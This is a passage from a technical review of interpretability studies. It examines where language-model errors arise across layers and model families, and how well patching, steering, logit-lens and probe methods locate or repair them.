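An adapter can do better, because its correction depends on the input. But it must compute that correction from the corrupted text, which sometimes lacks the necessary information. If a scanning error turns "8 apples" into "3 apples", a patch can restore the 8, but an adapter can't detect that the number is wrong. High recovery from patching may therefore mean only that the patch supplied the missing information.

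Whether a repair is worthwhile also depends on how many right answers it can break. Phi, Qwen and Llama solved 78 to 89 per cent of the uncorrupted problems, so a repair that disturbed the model generally could break many right answers. Garcia's attention adapters greatly improved counting, but the model had given few right answers there before the repair. Han and colleagues count the failures that steering corrected, which leaves out any right answers it broke.

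### Readable hazards, uncorrected answers

Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, tested repairs on medical triage, the task of picking out patients who need urgent help. Doctors had judged 144 of the 400 short test cases hazardous. Qwen2.5-7B recognised 65 of these (45 per cent), while a linear probe at layer 23 of 28 separated hazardous from harmless cases with an AUC of 0.982. Basu and colleagues describe the difference between these two results as a gap of 53 percentage points between the model's knowledge and its actions.

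The gap is smaller than that, because an AUC and a detection rate measure different things. The probe was right in 96 per cent of all 400 cases, and the model's answers were right in 70 per cent. The scoring program also missed urgent advice in the third person, such as "contact the patient's healthcare provider". The model recognised 73 per cent of the hazards when a better program scored its answers.

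It is also doubtful that the probe measured knowledge of danger. Its AUC was already 0.96 at layer 0, so the words in a case may be enough to separate hazardous cases from harmless ones. A doctor wrote 132 of the 144 hazardous cases for the study, while 188 of the 256 harmless ones were real patient messages. A probe that only distinguished cases written for the study from real messages would have an AUC of 0.83.

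To try to repair the errors, Basu and colleagues subtracted the model's average state on missed hazards from its average state on recognised ones, and added the resulting direction while the model answered. They did this at layer 22, where the logit lens showed the largest difference between the two groups, and at layer 23, where the probe did best. They call the layer 22 intervention activation patching, but it is a form of steering, because a missed hazard has no clean run to copy from.

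| Change to Qwen2.5-7B | Missed hazards corrected (of 79) | Recognised hazards lost (of 65) |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 22, strength 1 | 6 | 6 |
| Layer 22, strength 5 | 16 | 5 |
| Layer 23, strength 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Layer 23, strength 10 | 19 | 4 |
| Random direction, strength 1 | 7 | 7 |
| Random direction, strength 5 | 3 | 9 |

At strength 1, the chosen directions did no better than a random one. The equal numbers of gains and losses may come from a change in how the model picked its words, because the baseline answers used random sampling while the steered model always took its top token. Strong steering had an effect, but at best it left 60 of the 79 missed hazards uncorrected.

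Even that result may be too favourable, because the researchers tested the direction on the same cases they derived it from. The scoring program had also wrongly counted about half of the 79 cases as missed, so some "corrections" may only be changes of wording. The counts cover only hazardous cases, so they don't show whether strong steering caused false alarms on harmless ones.

Two other methods did worse. One used a sparse autoencoder, a network that describes a layer's vector as a combination of many features. Raising the 20 features most associated with hazards at layer 14 had no effect on which hazards the model recognised, even at double strength. Basu and colleagues suggest that later layers compensated, though the lack of any change could also mean that the edit never took effect. The other method used Steerling-8B, a model that passes its computation through 33,732 named medical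 concepts. Setting hazard-related concepts to zero corrected 17 of 85 missed hazards but made the model miss 25 of the 47 it had recognised, and random concepts gave similar results.

### When does a located layer help?

Steering can work well when the layer already represents the answer in a form the output uses. Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, measured how often the logit lens ranked the right token first at each layer, on tasks such as arithmetic and opposites. Steering worked best at the layers where the lens did this most often, with rank correlations of 0.63 to 0.92 across models and tasks. In Gemma-2-2B, steering "Big Ben is located in" towards Paris worked at layer 22 but had no effect at layer 13. A trained probe was more than 93 per cent accurate at every layer, including early ones where steering did nothing.

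The plain lens picked a layer with at least 99.7 per cent of the best possible effect in four of five tasks, while the tuned lens did so in one. Part of the agreement arises because both measures rise towards the end of the model, but a correlation of 0.51 remained after Billa controlled for depth. The method is less promising for repairing errors, because on prompts that Gemma-2-2B answered wrongly, the right token ranked first in at most 17 per cent of cases, even at the best layer.

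Probe accuracy is a less reliable guide to where to repair the error. In *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best*, Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026) studied models that accept text, sound and images. In Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, a probe read emotions best at the last layer, but adding a "joy" direction there had no more effect than adding a random one. Adding it at four earlier layers together raised a separate classifier's probability of joy by 0.55. The paper's headline ratio of 26 compares steering at these four layers with steering at one. Steering at layer 18 alone raised the probability by 0.15, with a confidence interval that just includes zero. In speech models, *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix* (2026) reports that the correlation between probe accuracy and steering benefit was almost zero in one setting and 0.64 in another.

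How far two groups of states lie apart along the steering direction itself can be more useful. Hundia, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Sweep Less, Steer More*, divided the distance between the groups' means by their typical spread:

d′ = |m₁ − m₂| / √((v₁ + v₂) / 2),

where m₁ and m₂ are the means and v₁ and v₂ the variances. They steered Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3.5-9B towards behaviours such as flattery in multiple-choice questions. The layer with the highest d′ gave a median of 83 per cent of the best gain found at any layer. Trying the top three layers and keeping the best gave 97 per cent, with 15 test runs instead of 110. Without a comparison with three randomly chosen layers, we can't tell how much of this is due to d′. The measure also narrows down the layers for a behaviour in general, and a related measure for individual answers was unreliable when the models wrote freely.

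Changing a single layer sometimes isn't enough, even when that layer is a suitable place for the repair. In *Stories in Space* (2026), the effect of steering a single layer disappeared within a few layers, while the effect of steering a range of layers lasted through to the output. This fits earlier evidence that neighbouring layers partly cancel each other's contributions.

The most successful repairs come from searching directly for a change that corrects the answers. In *RESCUE*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) looked for rows of the MLP weight matrices to switch off that would correct a model's mistakes without spoiling its right answers. They first trained the selection on corrected solutions, then refined it by letting the model write several answers and rewarding the better ones. Finally, they switched back on the rows that didn't need to be off and retrained only the rows still selected.

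Liu and colleagues raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy on five sets of similar mathematics problems from 0–4 per cent to 76–94 per cent by switching off less than half a per cent of the rows. In the sets where they also switched off random selections of the same size, the random selections gave an average accuracy of at most 13.5 per cent, even after the same optimisation. But the accuracies include the problems used in the search. On reworded problems, switching off the same rows raised accuracy by an average of 15 points in Qwen and 46 in Llama-3.1-8B, so much of the repair was specific to the original wording, at least in Qwen.

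Retraining the rows selected from a mixed set of errors raised accuracy on a general mathematics test from 80 to 91 per cent in Qwen and from 73 to 77 per cent in Llama. Ordinary adapters reached 88 per cent in Qwen and 50 per cent in Llama. The published scores are consistent with only 100 problems per test. If the tests were that small, the gain in Llama and the lead over adapters in Qwen could be due to chance. As with other repairs, success here doesn't show where the errors began.

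## Do model families go wrong at different depths?

A layer found in one model is a useful guide to another only if both models do similar work at similar depths. Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, looked for this similarity in 16 models from the GPT-2, Pythia, Phi, Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5 families, with 124 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They propose that all 16 process text in four stages.

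### Four stages that families may share

In the first stage, detokenisation, the model combines neighbouring tokens into words and names. Attention in these layers goes mostly to nearby tokens and becomes less local with depth. Removing the first layer ruined the output of every model tested.

In the second stage, the model computes features such as the sense of an ambiguous word. A probe that tests whether "bank" means the same thing in two sentences does best in the middle layers, where the logit lens doesn't yet show a confident prediction.

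The third stage starts around the model's midpoint, where it begins to turn these features into a prediction. Lad and colleagues searched the MLPs for *prediction neurons*, which strongly raise the scores of a few tokens, and *suppression neurons*, which strongly lower them. Prediction neurons appear around the start of this stage and are most common about 85 per cent of the way through the model. In the fourth stage, suppression neurons outnumber prediction neurons and the prediction sharpens.

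If these stages are real, a failure to assemble a word should begin early in any family, and a wrong choice between two candidate words should usually show up in the second half of the layers. But the boundaries are approximate, several stages can overlap in one layer, and a single token may not follow the average pattern. The families also differed in ways that Lad and colleagues don't explain. Swapping the last two layers ruined the predictions of some models but left GPT-2's largely intact. The best Phi models had five to eight times GPT-2's density of prediction and suppression neurons.

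### Answers become readable at different depths

In *Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?*, Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) compared model families on a single task. They gave 29 models short stories about family relationships. In one story, Michael's son John has a sister, Elizabeth, and the model should complete the last sentence, "Therefore, Elizabeth is Michael's", with "daughter". At each layer, they added up the probabilities that the logit lens gave to 14 words for relatives.

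In every model, these words received a very high total probability from a layer around two thirds of the way through. The exact depth differed between families but was consistent within them. It was latest in the Qwen2.5 models and earliest in Phi-4, while the Pythia models showed an irregular rise and fall.

A late reading can mean that a model works out the answer late, or that it holds the answer in a form the lens can't read until then. Patching, which doesn't depend on the lens, gives some support to the first explanation. In longer stories, information about the first relationship finished reaching the last token later in the Qwen2.5 models than in the Phi models. However, this comparison used at most 30 stories per setting.

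The depth at which answers appear is also different from the depth at which a model starts to prefer the wrong one. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tracked right and wrong answers through the layers on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The curves differed between models, but within each model the curves for right and wrong answers both stayed near zero and then began to rise at the same layer. So a family whose answers appear late doesn't necessarily go wrong late. To find out whether it does, we would have to look at the margin between the two answers.

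Da Silva and colleagues drew these curves to explain why a method called DoLa so often fails. DoLa favours tokens whose probability grows between an earlier layer and the last one, on the theory that factual knowledge emerges gradually in the later layers. Its inventors had reported results only for the first generation of Llama. On TruthfulQA, DoLa raised the accuracy of the first-generation Llama 7B from 26 to 32 per cent, made no difference to Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B or OLMo 7B, and lowered the accuracy of Qwen2 72B from 44 to 39 per cent. Because the effect differed between generations of Llama, results need to specify the version as well as the family.

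### The verdicts side by side

The next table collects results on where errors arise or how far they spread, from studies described in earlier sections.

| Study | Models | Kind of error | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | Reworded maths problems | Single-layer patching | Localised (43 of 60 corrected) |
| Han and colleagues | Mistral-7B v0.2 | Reworded maths problems | Single-layer patching | Distributed (3 of 60) |
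| Han and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | Reworded maths problems | Single-layer patching | Entangled (0 of 60) |
| Labiosa and colleagues | Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B v0.3, Qwen2.5-7B | Misspelled maths problems | Divergence at each layer | Builds up with depth |
| Labiosa and colleagues | Phi-3.5-mini, Gemma-2-9B | Misspelled maths problems | Divergence at each layer | Partly absorbed |
| Labiosa and colleagues | Qwen2.5-14B | Misspelled maths problems | Single-layer patching | 73% corrected in first third, 42% in last |
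| *In-Context Fixation* | Pythia-1B | Misleading labels | Patching several layers | 3 layers recover 98% |
| *In-Context Fixation* | Llama-3.2-1B | Misleading labels | Patching several layers | 5 layers recover 89% |
| Venkatesh | Llama-3.2-1B and 3B, Qwen2.5-1.5B | Counting repeated words | Logit lens | Wrong number written at 86–93% of depth |
| Datta and colleagues | Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen2.5-3B | Counting letters | Logit lens | Wrong number gains most in last two layers |
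| Ruscio and Thompson | Eight Llama, Qwen2.5 and Mistral models | Factual questions | Patching from a successful prompt format | Middle and late layers carry support for the answer; late attention contributes in some models only |

Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B fall into opposite classes in Han and colleagues' study but follow the same pattern in Labiosa and colleagues'. Both studies used the same Llama and Qwen models and took problems from the same collection of school mathematics. Both results could be true, because the clean and changed states could diverge in the same way in two models while a patch corrects only one of them. But neither result shows how Llama or Mistral fails in general.

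The classification of Qwen2.5 doesn't carry over to a larger model. By Han and colleagues' criteria, the failures of the 7B version are entangled, but the patching result for Qwen2.5-14B would make its failures localised. The classification of Llama has a similar problem, since Llama-3.2-1B needed a five-layer patch to recover from misleading labels.

In *In-Context Fixation*, the two measures even rank the same pair of models differently. The paper describes the collapse of the right label under the lens as sharper in Llama than in Pythia, yet finds by patching that the error is more spread out in Llama. (The two collapses are about equally wide, at four or five layers each. They differ more in depth, with the peak at layer 14 of 16 in Llama and layer 7 of 16 in Pythia.)

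### Is the late wrong count a shared mechanism?

The closest match between families is in counting repeated words. Venkatesh argues that the error can't be an artefact of one architecture or training recipe, because the wrong number appears at a similar relative depth in Llama and Qwen.

This similarity is less informative than it looks. In the three failing models, the lens showed no numbers until 75 to 81 per cent of the way through, so it could not have shown a wrong number earlier. In Llama-3.2-1B, that left only four layers where the wrong number could appear. The range of 86 to 93 per cent also depends on which layer counts as the writer. In Llama-3.2-3B, an MLP at 79 per cent had already put the same wrong number in the lead, but the right number then displaced it for two layers.

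Correct answers also appear late. In the two Qwen2.5 models that counted correctly, numbers first appeared at 75 and 88 per cent of the depth. When Llama-3.2-1B correctly counted a list of different words, its answer settled in the last two layers. Prediction neurons are also most common at about this depth. So the shared location may be where these models write any short answer, right or wrong.

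In letter counting, both families go wrong in the last two layers, but through different components. In Qwen2.5-3B, the last attention sublayer contributed about 9 percentage points to the wrong number's lead over the right one, the last MLP 8 and the MLP before it 4. In Llama-3.2-3B, the last MLP contributed about 7.5 points and the last attention sublayer only 0.2. Qwen nearly always answers 1, whereas Llama's answers are spread almost evenly over 1, 2 and 3. The difference in components may reflect this difference in answers.

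### Why the studies disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from the type of error. Labiosa and colleagues' two groups of models differ clearly for typos and scanning errors but not for homophones, where the recovery rates of Llama, Mistral and Qwen fall within the ranges for Phi and Gemma. The task seems to matter less. In Phi and Mistral, the only two models they checked, the curve of divergence had nearly the same shape for school mathematics, multiple-choice questions and a set of reasoning tasks (correlations above 0.95).

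The studies also measure different token positions. Labiosa and colleagues average the vectors over the whole prompt, while Han and colleagues apply the lens where the model gives its answer and patch the tokens that were changed. Damage that stays at the changed words can therefore look large in one study and not show up in the other.

The quality of the lens can make model families appear to differ when they don't. Han and colleagues' first divergence layers seem to differ greatly between families. They are listed below as relative depths.

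| | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs that failed | 28% | 41% | 61% |
| Other pairs | 36% | 46% | 70% |

The models come in the same order whether or not they failed, and the gaps between models are mostly larger than the gap between failures and other pairs within one model. Most of the contrast between models is therefore unrelated to errors. Curth and colleagues found that Qwen2.5 becomes readable late, which may explain the contrast. If Qwen's middle layers mostly show tokens unrelated to the problem, the two runs may show the same unrelated token for many layers, which would delay the first divergence. The double normalisation described earlier may have produced a similar false contrast between families.

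Patching doesn't work equally well in every model either. Labiosa and colleagues' identity patch passed their threshold in Llama-3-8B but not in Qwen2.5-7B or Mistral-7B. Llama-3-8B is also the only model that Han and colleagues classify as localised. The ceilings in the other two models, about two thirds, are too high to explain recoveries of 0 and 3 out of 60, but the match between the two findings is a reason to suspect the procedure before the model.

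*How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers* (2026) had a similar problem with factual statements. Single-layer patching had no clear effect in LLaMA-2 13B and Mistral 7B. In StableLM-2 1.6B it restored the full effect at every layer, even for control prompts, so it couldn't show where the model goes wrong. According to the paper, the null results don't show that the process is distributed, since the method may have missed a local one. The paper reports checking that patches reached the intended layer in LLaMA-2, Mistral and Llama 3.2, but doesn't mention StableLM-2 among the models checked.

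The studies also differ in whether they tested base or instruction-tuned models. Labiosa and colleagues used a base version of Gemma but instruction-tuned versions of the other models in their main comparison. Venkatesh tested only instruction-tuned models, and *In-Context Fixation* tested only base models.

Curth and colleagues found a case where later training may have mattered. For Phi-4-Reasoning, the lens showed the right relative at middle layers in up to half of the longest stories, but final accuracy was 10 per cent. Although this resembles late overwriting, the final top token was often a row of underscores, like a blank to fill in. Curth and colleagues suspect that later training had suited the model to a different prompt format. Datta and colleagues, by contrast, found the same late pattern in base and instruction-tuned versions, but tuning changed which numbers most models favoured.

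### One model cannot stand for a family

Han and colleagues tested one model from each family and call the resulting classes architecture-specific. *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (2026) likewise calls them an architecture-level taxonomy. But any two models differ in many ways, including size, training data and tuning. With only one model per family, the data can't separate the effect of family from the effects of these other differences. Testing many problems, here 677 pairs, makes the results for these three models more precise but doesn't solve this.

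Labiosa and colleagues more cautiously note that their two patterns coincide with family in the five models. In their measurements, the ratio of late to early divergence differs by 2.51 between the 1.5B and 14B versions of Qwen2.5, slightly more than the 2.39 between Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B. Anyone comparing one Qwen model with one Llama model could therefore mistake an effect of size for an effect of family.

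### What a sound comparison needs

A convincing comparison would include several models from each family, with overlapping sizes, and test whether the differences between families exceed those within them. It would give every model the same prompts and compare them on those where they all make the same error. Relative depth allows for different numbers of layers, but it doesn't match up token positions. *How Perturbations Propagate* left out the kind of layer comparison it had planned between GPT-2 and Qwen2.5 because the models have different numbers of layers and misspellings change the tokenisation. Using replacement words that take the same number of tokens in every model's vocabulary would avoid the tokenisation problem.

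If a study finds no significant difference between two families, they may be alike, or the study may have been too small to detect a difference. The comparison therefore also needs an *equivalence test*, which can support the claim that they are alike. The researchers decide how large a difference must be to matter, say 10 percentage points of relative depth. They then estimate the difference and its 90 per cent confidence interval, and call the families equivalent only if the whole interval lies between −10 and +10.

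For example, a hypothetical interval from −3 to 8 would show that the families are equivalent by this standard, and one from 12 to 20 would show a difference that matters. An interval from −6 to 20 would show neither, although an ordinary test would find no significant difference.

### An example from models that read images

In *Dual-Pathway Circuits*, Liu and colleagues ran both kinds of test on models that accept images as well as text. They asked each model whether an object was in a picture, choosing absent objects that often appear alongside the ones shown. For every model, the error was answering "yes" instead of "no". The five models were Qwen3-VL-8B, LLaVA-v1.6-7B (built on Mistral), Llama-3.2-Vision-11B and two sizes of InternVL3 (both built on Qwen2.5).

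Liu and colleagues added noise to the image's vectors and then restored one attention or MLP sublayer at a time. Restoring some sublayers had a larger effect when the model had answered correctly, and restoring others had a larger effect when it had answered wrongly. They call the first group the grounding pathway and the second the hallucination pathway. In all five models, the grounding sublayers were mostly in the middle and late layers, while the hallucination sublayers were concentrated in early layers and near the two ends of the network.

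Liu and colleagues then compared four of the models in pairs, leaving out the larger InternVL3. They tested simple counts of sublayers by location and found no significant difference in any of the six pairs, with p-values from 0.23 to 1.00. They take this as a sign of a shared pattern. The evidence is weak because the hallucination pathways contained only 6 to 30 sublayers, few enough that the test could have missed a substantial difference. No equivalence test supports this part of the claim.

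For a finer comparison, they used the equivalence test to check, for each pair of models, whether the effects at matching relative depths had a negligible correlation, meaning one between −0.3 and 0.3. A positive result means that the two models' layer-by-layer profiles have little in common, not that their families are alike.

| Pair | Correlation | 95% confidence interval | Correlation negligible? |
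|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL and LLaVA | −0.05 | −0.23 to 0.13 | Yes |
| LLaVA and Llama-3.2-Vision | 0.06 | −0.15 to 0.28 | Yes |
| Qwen3-VL and Llama-3.2-Vision | −0.20 | −0.37 to −0.03 | Undecided |
| LLaVA and InternVL3-8B | −0.21 | −0.39 to −0.02 | Undecided |
| Qwen3-VL and InternVL3-8B | 0.24 | 0.04 to 0.42 | Undecided |
| InternVL3-8B and Llama-3.2-Vision | −0.33 | −0.47 to −0.18 | Undecided |

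Liu and colleagues write that the undecided pairs are not significantly correlated, but all four intervals exclude zero, and three of the correlations are negative. In those three pairs, sublayers at the same relative depth tended to have opposite roles. The intervals may be too narrow, however, if neighbouring layers are not independent.

The only clearly positive correlation is between two models built on Qwen language models, which might suggest that models in the same family resemble each other. But the two sizes of InternVL3 were no more alike than models from different families. The results are consistent with the two pathways lying in roughly similar places across models, but they give little reason to assume that a particular layer identified in one model will be the right one in another, even within a family.

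### Models that remain uncompared

All the models in the table of verdicts have at most 14 billion parameters and came out in 2024 or earlier. Da Silva and colleagues tested models with up to 72 billion parameters, but they studied steering and the probabilities of answers, not where errors originate. Agarwal and colleagues' study of wrong plus and minus signs, described earlier, did examine errors in a 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model.

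Coverage is also uneven below that size. Mistral appears in the table only at 7 billion parameters, so we can't tell whether its results hold at other sizes. Labiosa and colleagues saw damage absorbed in one Phi model and one Gemma model. They compared different sizes only within Qwen2.5 and Llama, two of the three families in which damage builds up. The table includes no text-only model from Qwen3, Gemma 3 or later generations, and no mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their weights for each token. Outside researchers can't run these tests on closed models such as GPT or Claude because they can't access the weights.

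## Does architecture or training explain the differences?

Pythia-1B and Llama-3.2-1B both have 16 layers, but when *In-Context Fixation* tested them by patching, the effect of misleading labels was spread over more layers in Llama. The cause could be architectural, since Pythia runs attention and the MLP in parallel within each layer, while Llama runs the MLP after attention. Llama-3.2-1B also uses the same matrix to turn tokens into vectors and to score them at the end, while Pythia uses two. But the models also have different tokenisers, and Llama was trained on far more text, so comparing these two models can't show which difference is responsible.

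The same problem affects larger comparisons, because model families can differ in architecture, tokeniser, training data, objective and post-training (any training after the first long round on text) all at once. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) found that early attention layers contribute more than MLPs to recalling facts in Qwen-based models, whereas earlier studies of other models had pointed to MLPs. The paper suggests architectural differences as a possible reason, but Qwen's training data could explain the result equally well.

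### Designs that separate the causes

To separate the causes, researchers have to hold some of them fixed. Four designs do this to different degrees.

| Design | What varies | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| One architecture, trained differently | Data, objective or post-training | Whether another architecture would respond in the same way |
| One recipe, several architectures | The architecture | Whether the difference would survive another recipe |
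| Repeated runs with new seeds | Initial weights, often the order of the data | Why families differ, though it shows how much runs differ by chance |
| Several sizes within a family | Width and depth, usually together | Which of the two matters |

Fine-tuning a released base model is the way to vary training under one architecture that takes the least compute. Another way is to compare saved checkpoints from a single training run. *Functional Depth Is Learned* (2026) does this in three model families to track how large an effect neighbouring layers produce only in combination. The architecture stays the same throughout a run, so any change in this effect comes from training.

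Models of different sizes in the same family can differ in more than width and depth. Qwen3 models with up to 4 billion parameters share one matrix between input and output, while those with 8 billion or more use separate matrices (Lopardo, Harish and colleagues, 2026, *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space*). A difference between Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B could therefore come from whether the matrices are shared.

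### How much changes with the seed alone?

A random seed determines a model's initial weights, and often the order in which it sees its data. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, compared nine seeds of each of four Pythia models with 14 to 410 million parameters. In every run, attention heads that attend to the previous token emerged after roughly 1,000 training steps, but their location varied. In the 14M model, the strongest ones were in layer 3 in some runs and layer 4 in others. That model has six layers, so the difference is 17 per cent of its depth. Trott measured where the heads attend but did not test their effect on the output.

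*Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) studied small transformers trained on sequences of brackets. One seed solved the task about as well as the others, but its specialised attention was in layer 0 instead of layer 1. Studying only that run would have led to the wrong layer for the rest.

Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) found in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* that heads in middle layers varied most between runs, and more so in deeper models, while the residual stream was comparatively stable. An error traced to one middle-layer head may therefore be harder to reproduce in a second run than one traced to the residual stream at a certain depth.

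*Logic Before Language* (2026) reports even closer agreement. The pattern of which layers resemble each other correlated above 0.99 across three seeds. But these runs began with transformer blocks that had already been trained on symbolic derivations, and they may all have started from the same blocks. Neighbouring layers also tend to resemble each other in any transformer, which makes high correlations easy to get. By contrast, *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026) shows that runs with different seeds developed visibly different representations at layer 5 early in pretraining, and the differences persisted.

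A difference between Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B should be larger than the difference between two pretraining runs of the same model before anyone attributes it to architecture or data. Outside researchers can't make that comparison, because the developers released only one run of each.

### Seven descendants of one base model

Zhou kept the architecture and pretraining fixed by comparing Llama-3.1-8B with seven models that various developers had fine-tuned from it. Given the same text, the base model and a descendant usually agree on the next token for a while. At their first disagreement, Zhou measured the margin between the descendant's token and the base model's token for all four combinations of one model's early layers with either model's late layers, splitting at layer 19 of 32. All four used the descendant's final normalisation and unembedding. Feeding the state from a model's early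 layers into its own late layers reproduced its normal output exactly, so the procedure itself added no error.

OpenMath2 is a descendant of the base model with extra training on mathematics. On mathematics prompts, replacing the base model's late layers with OpenMath2's raised the margin by 3.430 logits when the early layers came from the base model and by 3.275 logits when they came from OpenMath2. Zhou's measure C is the second effect minus the first, about −0.15, and its confidence interval includes zero. OpenMath2's late layers therefore work about equally well with early layers that never had the extra training.

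The other descendants gave different results on a common set of 1,400 prompts.

| Descendant of Llama-3.1-8B | C, in logits |
|---|---|
| OpenMath2 | −0.54 |
| Tulu, after supervised fine-tuning | +0.46 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill | +1.39 |
| Meta's instruction-tuned version | +1.57 |
| Hermes-3 | +1.65 |
| Tulu, after preference training | +1.73 |
| Tulu, final version | +2.20 |

The three Tulu models are successive stages of one model, so the table contains only five separate lines of training. Their values span 2.7 logits, even though all the models share the same architecture, tokeniser and pretraining. Zhou also compared base and instruction-tuned versions in five families (Llama, Qwen3, Qwen2.5, Mistral and OLMo-2), where the values span only 1.3 logits, from +1.25 to +2.53. The two ranges come from different prompts, and the first is widened by a mathematics model. Each descendant also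 has its own points of disagreement with the base model, so the values don't all describe the same tokens.

More training alone doesn't produce a large C. When Zhou continued training the base model on code or biomedical text, C stayed within 0.02 of zero on the common prompts. But it reached 0.28 for the biomedical model on biomedical prompts.

### Changing only how the request is made

The released descendants differ in data, objective and amount of training, so Zhou also ran a controlled experiment. Zhou fine-tuned two versions of each base model to give the same answers in four formats: plain text, JSON, XML and reversed spelling. One version received the format as an ordinary instruction, and the other as a made-up code such as "DAX". The questions, answers and number of training steps were the same for both versions.

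| Base model | Seed | C with instructions | C with codes | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 60 | +0.83 | +3.88 | +3.05 |
| Qwen3-4B | 61 | +0.37 | +9.87 | +9.50 |
| Qwen3-4B | 62 | +1.58 | +5.71 | +4.13 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 60 | −4.55 | −2.45 | +2.09 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61 | −6.22 | −2.50 | +3.72 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62 | −3.82 | +2.91 | +6.73 |

Using codes raised C by an average of 5.56 logits in Qwen and 4.18 in Llama. C rose in all six comparisons, although the size of the increase varied threefold between seeds. Zhou suggests that a base model already responds to ordinary instructions, while a new code must first acquire a meaning in the early layers, so the late layers depend on them.

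The table also shows one recipe applied to two base models. With instructions, C averages +0.9 in Qwen and −4.9 in Llama, a gap of 5.8 logits. With codes, the gap is 7.2. The choice of base model therefore mattered at least as much as the change in training. (C can be negative when the new early layers have already raised the margin, leaving less for the late layers to add.) The base models differ in size and pretraining as well as architecture, so we can't attribute these gaps to architecture either.

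C measures how a learned behaviour is divided between early and late layers. It doesn't show where errors arise, because neither of the two tokens has to be wrong. In a separate test on school mathematics, Zhou forced two descendants to continue from either their own token or the base model's. Both reached the right answer slightly more often from their own token. Meta's version scored 74.9 per cent with its own token and 71.7 per cent with the base model's, while the final Tulu model scored 80.9 and 78.4 per cent.

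### A wrong preference that later layers correct

In *Wrong Before Right*, Deng (2026) studied middle layers that favour the wrong answer before later layers correct it, the reverse of late overwriting. The main test used 278 pairs of prompts that differ in one element, such as a "not", that reverses the right answer. Deng computed the difference in differences at each layer and recorded the *dip*, the furthest it went in the wrong direction between 25 and 90 per cent of the model's depth. To check that the dip wasn't an artefact of the lens, Deng copied middle-layer states into a neutral prompt and measured which answer they promoted. Every model was right on at least 97 per cent of the pairs, so few of these dips ended in an error.

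Instruction tuning changed this second, causal measure of the dip by different amounts. In Qwen2.5, the change was close to zero at 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters and between +0.14 and +0.18 from 3 to 32 billion. It was +0.06 in Mistral-7B and −0.03 in both Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B. Of the two decreases, only Llama's was statistically significant, but at least one result this strong would turn up about 18 per cent of the time even if tuning had no effect in any of the nine models. The difference between the changes in Llama and Qwen2.5-7B is much more certain, at 0.17 with a standard error of about 0.02.

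Deng attributes the contrast to the tuning recipe. Subtracting the base model's dip removes anything the architecture contributes equally to both versions, but the same recipe could still have different effects in different architectures.

Deng's training experiment is better evidence about the effect of training. Each base model learned the task either from the right answers alone or from the right answers plus a penalty whenever the logit lens showed the wrong answer ahead of the right one in the middle layers. The table gives the causal measure of the dip.

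| Base model | Before training | Answers only | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.129 | 0.360 | 0.043 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.230 | 0.378 | 0.068 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.049 | 0.021 | −0.061 |

The penalty reduced the dip by 67 per cent in the smaller Qwen model and 70 per cent in the larger one, while training on answers alone increased it in both. So with the architecture fixed, the dip differed more than fivefold between the two training objectives, even though the resulting models were almost equally accurate. In Llama, training on answers alone slightly reduced the dip, but Llama's values may be too small for the direction of this change to mean much.

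The dip also helps predict which answers fail when the late layers are damaged. Deng removed what the last 15 per cent of layers add to the residual stream. In Qwen2.5-7B, this changed the model's answer on 11 per cent of the pairs with the largest dips (the top third) and on none of the pairs with the smallest (the bottom third). On another set of pairs, about who did what to whom, the figures were 29 and 3 per cent.

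Deng also trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B to give the wrong answer, and both learned to do so every time. The last point at which the model's internal preference disagreed with its output moved from 52 to 64 per cent of the depth in Qwen, but from 44 to 41 per cent in Llama. The same training seems to have produced the same errors at different depths. These depths appear to come from the logit lens, which Deng warns against using to compare model families.

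The warning is justified because the two measures ranked the models in opposite orders before training. The lens showed a larger dip for Llama-3-8B (0.72) than for Qwen2.5-1.5B (0.49), but the causal measure was much lower for Llama (0.05) than for Qwen (0.13).

### Before and after instruction tuning

*Encoded but Not Decoded* (Lu, Wang and Huang, 2026) examines actual errors more directly. In "John told Mary to leave", Mary is the one who is to leave, but in "John promised Mary to leave", it is John. The researchers wrote 48 such sentences in English, Chinese and German and tested whether models preferred the right person. They compared the accuracy of the models' answers with that of the logit lens and a trained probe, each at its best layer. The table gives these accuracies in per cent, before and after instruction tuning.

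| Model | Answers | Best lens layer | Best probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 59 → 51 | 71 → 67 | 94 → 83 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 57 → 51 | 69 → 58 | 81 → 63 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 71 → 77 | not given | 99 → 96 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 71 → 71 | not given | 96 → 75 |

Lu and colleagues conclude that tuning harms the use of this information more than the information itself. For Qwen3-0.6B, they compare a 14 per cent relative drop in right answers with an 11 per cent relative drop in correct probe readings. In percentage points, however, probe accuracy fell more. These drops amount to only 8 fewer right answers out of 96 and 5 fewer correct probe readings out of 48. In both Llama models, probe accuracy clearly fell more than answer accuracy.

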